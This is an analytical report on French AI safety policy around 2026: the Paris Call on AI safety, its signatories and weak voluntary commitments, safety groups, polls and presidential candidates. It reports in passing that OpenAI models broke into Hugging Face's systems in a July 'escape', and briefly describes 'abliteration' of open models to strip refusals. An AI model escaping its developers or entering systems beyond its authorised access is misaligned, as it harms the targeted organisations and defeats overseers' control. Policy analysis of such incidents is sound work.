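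Legislation moved more slowly than the government's rhetoric. The cybersecurity bill, which would apply the EU's NIS2 directive, would have done more for French supermarkets than any declaration about frontier models, but it was still stuck in the National Assembly, according to Loupia.

### The Élysée meeting of 9 November

Three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online described it as a gathering of European AI practitioners and researchers under the label "Global Tech Thinkers". The meeting turned out to be larger, with about 50 people taking part in Paris or by video on the day the Paris Peace Forum opened. They included Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined but did not sign the declaration.

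The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. They are six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organisations, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

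By the next day the list had changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine governments. It leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation, and lists no civil society organisations. Britain's signature was a small diplomatic success for Macron, since Britain had refused to sign his statement in 2025.

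Google, Meta and xAI are missing from both lists, as are China and the United States. The absence of Germany and Italy is more surprising, because they were France's allies on AI rules in 2023. Germany had signed the September call but did not sign the French one, while France signed its own call but not the September one. Only Canada, Finland and the Netherlands are known to have signed both.

The list includes both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Four months earlier, one company's models had broken into the other's systems, and both now promised to share information about such incidents.

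### What the signatories promised

Macron summed up the results on social media as commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. "Everyone" overstates the support, given who took part without signing, and the full text has more qualifications than his summary suggests.

| Macron's priority | What the text promises | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, public assessment of the most advanced models | A common framework for evaluation; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format; a public repository of tests and results | Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
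| Shared alerts after serious incidents | Early warning systems, and confidential channels for whistleblowers | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Accountability for developers | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; disclosure of known risks; mechanisms to shut models down | Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible after a large-scale disaster |

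The developers' promise on shutdowns is the most important new one. It covers models "during training and internal use", which is when the July escape happened. The AI Act largely exempts development before a model reaches the market, so the signatories have loosely promised something that European law may not require. The promise applies to operations within the developer's control. Mistral can therefore keep it for models on its own servers but not for copies that customers have downloaded.

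The text is franker about open models than the French government had been. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In May, the French press kit had still called the security risks of open source "supposed". But the developers do not say what they will do about the problem, and they add that the benefits of open-weight models must be preserved, so Mistral and Hugging Face could sign the text without changing how they release models.

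The signatory governments commit to offering channels through which employees can report systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. This is better for whistleblowers than the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters removed whistleblower protection at the last stage. The commitment requires little change in the EU, because the AI Office already has such a channel, but Canada, Japan and the other non-European signatories made the same promise.

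None of the text is legally binding, and Government.nl lists it as a "diplomatic statement". The signatories set no deadline or penalty, created no secretariat and did not say when they would meet again. The force of the strongest sentence, on "strict compliance" with safety standards, depends on how strict each country's standards are. For companies that operate in the EU, the AI Act and the Code of Practice are stricter on most points, including how quickly companies must report an incident.

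The published versions differ slightly, which shows how little the wording was tied to any mechanism for carrying it out. In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list. In arms control, verification means inspectors and access to sites, but the signatories could add the word here without having to provide either.

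The Paris Call's voluntary form has some advantages. The September call had more than twice as many governments behind it, but none of the companies that build the models. Macron got Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral to accept the same wording on loss of control and outside evaluation within four months of the escapes. A treaty would have taken years. The case for a voluntary text is weaker for companies that have broken voluntary promises before. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as a foundation, even though Mistral never published the framework it had promised there. If Mistral publishes one now, the Paris Call will have achieved something that SaferAI's ratings did not.

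The follow-up will depend largely on other countries. The United States takes over the G7 in 2027, and Britain wants to bring international AI standards to that year's G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

### Compared with February 2025

Two texts signed in Paris 21 months apart have very little wording in common.

| | Statement of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
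|---|---|---|
| **Who signed** | About 60 states and regional unions, including China; no companies | Nine governments, at least nine companies and four civil society groups; not China |
| **Main subject** | Access, innovation, work and sustainability | Evaluation, accountability and incidents |
| **Dangers named** | Risks to the integrity of information | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
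| **Seoul commitments** | Signatories "note" them | Groundwork for "concrete cooperation" |
| **Duties for developers** | None | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and internal oversight, all voluntary |
| **Energy, jobs and market power** | Prominent | Absent |

The clearest change is in which dangers are discussed. At the 2025 summit, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", in the words of an article for RUSI. The president who hosted that summit has now signed a text about models whose aims do not match their developers' intentions. The signatories list earlier steps they are building on, from the Hiroshima process to the September call that France refused to sign, but do not mention the Paris summit.

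The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and eTrade for all praised its explicit call to avoid market concentration. The Paris Call drops both subjects and doesn't mention jobs. Sierra Leone is the only clear case of a developing country among its signatories, although including developing countries was one of the better reasons for the 2025 programme. In both 2025 and 2026, the government seems to have treated these subjects as alternatives to safety, when it could have addressed them together.

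After the 2025 summit, the article on eTrade for all announced the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative" and compared the safety groups to the fact-checkers whom social media companies had just abandoned. That announcement now looks premature. But the official reasoning has changed less than the vocabulary, and still treats safety as a way to help AI spread. The signatories of the Paris Call want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and in 2025 Macron defended European rules by arguing that people would not use technology they distrusted. The government now has specific dangers in mind, however, and a reason to think that they could stop AI from spreading.

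### SaferAI signed, CeSIA did not

Henry Papadatos signed the declaration for SaferAI. Two other French signatories were Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, for AI Safety Connect, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, for Ifri, a research institute on international relations. French groups had thus moved from submitting comments before a summit to signing the resulting declaration, although signing does not oblige any government to consult them.

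The text calls for common technical standards, comparable results, clear responsibilities inside companies and outside checks, all of which SaferAI has promoted for years. Signing was sensible for an organisation that advises companies and needs their cooperation. SaferAI can also now grade Mistral, OpenAI and the others against a new list of promises, which would be the best use of its signature.

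CeSIA is not among the listed signatories, though the published lists name only those who signed and so do not show whether it was invited to the meeting. It told the press that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had agreed on no shared limits for risk. This criticism is consistent with what CeSIA wrote after New Delhi, when it predicted that voluntary principles would be abandoned, circumvented or ignored, and asked for an international agency that could check compliance. The Paris Call does not meet that standard. CeSIA was also weeks away from the deadline it had set for an agreement on red lines, and would have found it awkward to praise a text that contained none.

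CeSIA had tried to take part in the G7 work. In May, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that organises an annual conference on global problems, sent researchers a questionnaire about AI and cybersecurity. They intended the results to inform discussions between the G7's digital ministries, according to their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026). Answers were due on 19 May. The officials drafting the ministers' declaration held their last round of talks a week later, which left almost no time to read, summarise and use the answers.

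CeSIA did adapt the questionnaire to its audience. Nearly every question is about cyberattacks, research funding or data, and "undesirable autonomous behaviours" appear only near the end, in a list of related subjects. This was probably the right way to approach ministries that had ranked misuse first. It also means the consultation cannot explain why loss of control entered the French text in November.

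Pause IA wanted much more than either group. Boero had announced its march for an international treaty before the Élysée meeting, and the march took place in the same week as a presidential text that contains no call for such a treaty.

### Why the government changed

The incidents are the best explanation for the subject of the Paris Call. In May the French presidency asked its partners to recognise misuse, and the ministers did. The November text also covered loss of control and models in training, and the July escapes are the obvious event in between. Macron's post supports this reading, because he pointed to events rather than arguments about the future when he wrote that "we have already seen" that AI involves real risks to collective security.

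Two dates don't fit so well with the idea that Mythos and the escapes brought the government back to AI safety. The government presented its priorities for the G7 digital programme on 3 February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. If safe AI was already at the top of the list, something other than Mythos put it there, perhaps a G7 president's need for subjects on which seven countries can agree. The escapes were already public in September, when France passed up the chance to join more than 20 other governments in responding to them.

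France's search for a role explains the September refusal much better. Signing the Finnish call would have made France one signatory among many, whereas the Paris Call has a French name, and the president hosted the meeting and announced the result himself. France has few models near the frontier, and the June shutdown showed how little say it had over the American ones. Setting standards for testing gives such a country some influence over models it did not build. CeSIA had made this argument to the government in May. Its *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* said that if even Washington was ready to tighten its control of AI, France had "a card to play".

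But ambition alone cannot explain why Macron chose safety, because he also wanted a leading role in February 2025 and sought it through investment and open models. The government has added safety to its industrial policy without removing anything from it. On 2 December, three weeks after the Paris Call, the Élysée announced the EFAI research laboratory and published a second "Paris call", this one for European technological and industrial leadership.

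EFAI also shows that the safety groups and the government can have similar ideas without either having persuaded the other. In November 2025, CeSIA, Bengio and several European universities published a plan, promoted by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), for countries to develop advanced AI together by pooling computing power, data and talent. A year later, seven governments announced that they would pool computing power. They could have taken the idea from the plan or from the proposals for a European research centre modelled on CERN, or they could have been responding to the price of chips.

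The evidence for persuasion by French groups is the weakest of the three. SaferAI's signature shows that it supported the final text, not that it wrote any of it. Several of its long-standing demands are in the declaration, but most were already in the EU's Code of Practice, which French officials had followed throughout. No official is known to have credited CeSIA or SaferAI with the change. Years of briefings may have made a real but unmeasurable contribution by helping civil servants understand the July escapes when they happened.

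The companies' influence is easier to trace. At Évian, Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. Five months later, he took part in a meeting whose first commitment was a common framework for evaluating models, with shared standards and published results. Bengio and the French groups had been asking for this for longer and wanted it to be compulsory, but the president published the version that the companies were willing to sign.

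## Public opinion and the 2027 presidential election

French ministers have often listened to the safety groups but seldom followed their advice. CeSIA's submission to the Paris summit had no visible effect on the final statement, and the government backed the Digital Omnibus despite the group's objections. The groups can also put pressure on the government through voters. The president sets French AI policy, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term in 2027. Candidates who need votes have more reason to listen than ministers who have already chosen a policy. In May 2026, shortly before France hosted the G7's digital ministers, CeSIA published an opinion poll and wrote that France had a "democratic mandate" to act on AI safety.

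### The OpinionWay poll and its wording

The polling company OpinionWay carried out the survey for CeSIA. Only 8% of respondents wanted France and Europe to develop AI faster, while 42% wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause. When asked about priorities, 62% said AI should be oriented above all towards "safety, rights and ethics", and 21% chose "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten wanted countries to agree to ban AI that endangers people's lives or basic rights. Most respondents also worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons (78%) and that people could lose control of some systems (75%).

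CeSIA did not say in its announcement how many people OpinionWay had interviewed or when, and it quoted only fragments of the questions. The 8% who favoured accelerated development and the 42% who favoured a slowdown or pause add up to half the sample. The other half chose something in between or had no opinion, yet CeSIA wrote that opposition to accelerated development was unanimous. It also reported the slowdown and the pause as one figure, so readers cannot tell how many people wanted AI development to stop.

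The question on priorities grouped three attractive aims in one answer and two in the other. Someone who cares about privacy and someone who fears engineered viruses would both have picked "safety, rights and ethics", and a third person might have understood *sécurité* as protection against hackers. Respondents had to choose one answer, although many presumably want AI that is both safe and innovative.

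A few weeks later, another pollster, Elabe, offered respondents a middle answer. It questioned 1,503 adults on 1 and 2 June for the Hauts-de-France regional council, which has no stake in the safety debate. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reports that 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, and 43% preferred rules balanced with innovation. CeSIA's three-to-one majority would therefore probably have been much smaller if its poll had offered a middle answer. But nine in ten of Elabe's respondents chose an answer that included rules, so its poll also shows public demand for regulation.

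### Extinction, pause and competition

Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked a much blunter question about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. It surveyed 2,094 French adults online between 13 and 15 September, and more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. *IA avancée* (Levy, 2026) reports that 62.3% of the French respondents considered this risk at least moderate.

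| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Share of French respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 12.2% |
| Substantial | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26.6% |
| None | 6.3% |
| Low, or no opinion | about 31% |

The headline of Loupia (2026), *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, counts the first three answers as belief in a "real" risk, which is a generous reading of "moderate". Without that answer, the share falls to 35.7%, which is still remarkable given that the French government had hung banners against "science fiction" at its own summit 19 months earlier.

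The poll's timing probably raised the figures. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month more than 1,200 employees of American laboratories called for international coordination and a slowdown. On 8 September, five days before the fieldwork began, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI development was out of control. But the French results were similar to those in the other countries surveyed. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk.

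Among the French respondents, 48.3% wanted to halt the most advanced models and 33.4% wanted to keep developing them for their benefits. Levy describes the first answer as a suspension. Vesti.az, also citing Politico, says it meant that development has gone far enough and should slow down. A suspension and a slowdown are different policies, so the 48.3% figure is not clear evidence of support for a full stop.

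The French were much less sure when asked about competition. If safer AI meant that France fell behind, 42.6% would accept it and 40.2% would not, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie in this sample. Half of the men would not accept falling behind, compared with 31% of the women. In Britain and Canada, about 53% of respondents would accept it. This question comes closest to the choice that French ministers believe they face, and the safety groups do not have majority support on it.

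Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, interprets these results as a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it. The 22% of respondents who never used AI fit this explanation. But French 18-to-24-year-olds had the most experience of AI, with only 4.8% never using it, and they were also the age group most likely to want a pause, at 55.3%. Familiarity may still reassure people in the long run.

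The safety groups depend heavily on warnings from people inside the AI companies, and the poll also measured how much the public trusts these warnings. Of the French respondents, 49.2% thought the warnings were sincere, while a quarter thought they were a marketing ploy, rising to a third among 25-to-34-year-olds.

### What people propose when nobody prompts them

A pollster who asks about extinction puts the idea in front of people. In France's 2025 national consultation on AI, the participants wrote the proposals themselves. The organisers asked how AI could improve French people's lives while limiting the risks. According to their report, *Dialogue national IA*, 33,922 people took part, submitting 1,025 proposals and casting 102,236 votes. (The closing date in the report, October 2024, is before the opening date and is evidently a misprint for 2025.)

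The organisers then grouped similar proposals and averaged the votes on each group.

| Subject | Proposals | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory labels where people use AI | 26 | 82% | 9% |
| Human control over decisions | 25 | 78% | 11% |
| Legal responsibility for AI companies | 7 | 77% | 12% |
| International rules | 7 | 75% | 14% |
| Public control of AI and sovereignty | 11 | 49% | 25% |
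| Strict limits or bans on the use of AI | 16 | 45% | 38% |

International rules and company liability were popular, which agrees with CeSIA's poll. Bans had much less support than rules, although participants were mostly thinking of bans in schools, on social media or for children, not of a halt to training new models.

None of the 16 main ideas in the report concerns weapons or an AI that escapes its developers. In the consultation, "human control" means that a person should make the decision in a court case, a benefits claim or a job application. The result suggests that severe risks are not what the French think of first, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to catastrophe, because the organisers' question steered people towards everyday life and the participants chose to take part.

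### Whether it moves votes

People who tell pollsters that AI might end humanity may still vote on other issues, such as pensions. The party figures in the Politico poll also give candidates little reason to campaign on the risk. The halt was supported by 55.8% of voters for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% of those for Macron's alliance Ensemble and 48.4% of those for the far-right Rassemblement national. CeSIA presents this agreement across the parties as a strength, and it makes the subject safe for any politician to raise, but a candidate wins few votes from rivals by taking a position that the rivals' supporters already share.

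Many people also have no firm opinion of AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), a nine-country survey, found that between 41% and 45% of respondents in France and four other countries were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. It also found that Europeans wanted rules rather than bans, much as the French consultation had found.

Jobs are a more familiar reason than safety to care about AI regulation. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) analysed a survey from spring 2024 covering 11 countries. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor generative AI. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when respondents considered job losses that brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when firms also created new jobs. These effects appeared across the political spectrum,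 including among radical-right voters.

In October, *Qui financera l'IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?* (Legouge, 2026) described AI as a major subject in the presidential race because of jobs, pensions, sovereignty and investment. The pollster Ifop asked 1,000 adults in July how they felt about the use of AI in the election, and fear and distrust dominated the answers (Ifop, *Présidentielle 2027*, 2026). This unease is more about faked videos and manipulation than about AI laboratories, but it may make voters more receptive to a politician's promise to control AI.

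### Newsletters, videos and marches

CeSIA tries to make severe AI risks familiar before people have to vote on them. The May issue of its newsletter, published in French with an English version, opens with the poll and continues with short items on new AI abilities, safety research, geopolitics and law. Not all the items are alarming; one reports that a model from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, can detect pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis. The newsletter suits officials and journalists who want to keep up with AI, but it probably reaches few people who do not already follow the subject.

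The most successful YouTube video that CeSIA helped with drew roughly 90 times as many views in a month as the national consultation had participants. View counts do not measure whether people changed their minds, and no French poll compares viewers with non-viewers.

Pause IA relies on demonstrations, such as its November march for a treaty. Activists from the wider PauseAI movement had brought similar warnings to the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September. Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates PauseAI in Belgium, said Anthropic had estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The figure appears to come from Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, who gave it as a personal estimate, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026). An individual's guess is much weaker evidence than a company's finding, and confusing the two could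 damage the credibility of a movement that sceptics accuse of panic.

### A pause and a rulebook

Pause IA and the groups that want regulation help each other in some ways. Compulsory audits look moderate beside a demand to stop, and marches are easier to televise than technical standards. The demand for a slowdown has also become more respectable. In September, Ursula von der Leyen supported one in her annual speech to the European Parliament, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated his own call for one, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

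Pause IA also has a good answer to the fear of falling behind. It asks for a treaty that would bind the United States and China, so France would not have to stop alone. A French politician could endorse that at almost no risk, because it would require nothing of Mistral until both countries agreed. CeSIA's demand for independent audits is more realistic and more awkward, since a French developer would have to accept them even if its foreign rivals refused.

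Efforts to regulate AI and efforts to pause it also hinder each other. An official who sees audits as a first step towards a halt will resist them, and the French groups are connected closely enough to encourage that suspicion. CeSIA organised the red-lines Call, which the international PauseAI movement signed. SaferAI has more to lose from being associated with a pause, because it advises companies that have no intention of stopping. Regulation can in turn weaken the case for a pause. If a model passes a compulsory test, its developer can tell the public that the state has approved it, and Pause IA will find it harder to explain why the model should not exist.

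### What the candidates say

Representatives of the main parties debated AI in Marseille in September. In Regards' *IA*, Pillaud-Vivien described the main division as between a left that wanted more regulation and a right that wanted to let entrepreneurs work. On 4 December, five presidential candidates debated the subject for almost two hours on the news channel BFMTV, at the Adopt AI summit in Paris. According to RTL's *EN DIRECT* (2026), this was 134 days before the first round.

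| Speaker | Party | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Marseille, September** | | |
| Olivier Faure | Socialists | A scientific panel and regular summits on the model of climate policy; an authority to assess AI systems' risks |
| Manuel Bompard | La France insoumise (radical left) | International regulation; public investment and economic planning |
| Alexandre Loubet | Rassemblement national | Specialise in fields where France is strong, such as robotics |
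| Sarah Knafo | Reconquête (far right) | Use AI to cut 800,000 civil servants |
| **BFMTV, December** | | |
| Marine Le Pen | Rassemblement national | More AI in ministries, to make civil servants more productive |
| Bruno Retailleau | Les Républicains (right) | Save nearly 300,000 civil service posts, half by redeployment and half through retirement |
| Édouard Philippe | Horizons (centre-right) | Reorganise the state and reduce staff somewhat |
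| Raphaël Glucksmann | Socialists and Place publique | Make AI and robots help to pay for the welfare state; no job cuts |

Faure's proposals came closest to the safety groups' programme. His scientific panel would do similar work to the International AI Safety Report. He also proposed an authority to assess AI systems, a role INESIA lacks the legal powers to fill. Glucksmann is the Socialists' candidate, so these proposals have a fairly direct route into a presidential manifesto.

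Bompard complained that France was absent from a United Nations working group of about 20 countries. He was probably referring to the September call for control of frontier AI, which was backed by 21 countries but was not a UN body. If so, at least one party, La France insoumise, had noticed the government's refusal to sign, but it had no candidate on the BFMTV stage.

The December debate was mostly about money, jobs and the state. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists the civil service, the welfare system and Europe in its headline. Glucksmann objected that his rivals were using AI to return to their old obsession with the number of civil servants. The candidates may have mentioned severe risks during the two-hour debate, but LCP, RTL and Euronews all led their coverage with other subjects.

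Loupia's *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (2026) reports that all five candidates, including the former prime minister Gabriel Attal, wanted "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing the technology and European digital rules. Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) adds that they clashed over how to achieve sovereignty. After the Marseille debate, *Regards* observed that the word "sovereign" covers opposite plans, since some politicians want to attract American companies' data centres and others want to do without those companies.

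The difference matters for safety because an American data centre near Marseille would give France jobs and tax revenue but no say in how the company tests its models. The state can more easily inspect a French developer, but the politicians who support that developer may also want to protect it from inspection. Mistral can expect support from any candidate who wants French models, and no candidate appears to have made that support conditional on the safety framework Mistral promised in Seoul.

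The split over European rules could affect the safety groups more than anything the candidates say about extinction. The AI Act is the only binding law in France on the most advanced models. A president who disliked it could not repeal it alone, but could join other governments in trying to weaken it again, as France did in 2023.

### What the groups ask for

CeSIA's closest equivalent to an election platform is the four measures it tested in its poll: international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and compulsory incident reporting. It says each had a large majority across the political spectrum. Pause IA asks for its treaty. Neither organisation appears to have obtained a written commitment from a candidate.

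Much of this depends on Brussels, Washington or Beijing, so candidates can easily agree and then do nothing. A French president could take some related steps without them, such as signing the September call, asking parliament to give INESIA power to demand access to models, or requiring Mistral to publish its framework before ministries renew their contracts. These steps are smaller than a treaty, but voters could check within a year whether the winner had kept a promise to take them.
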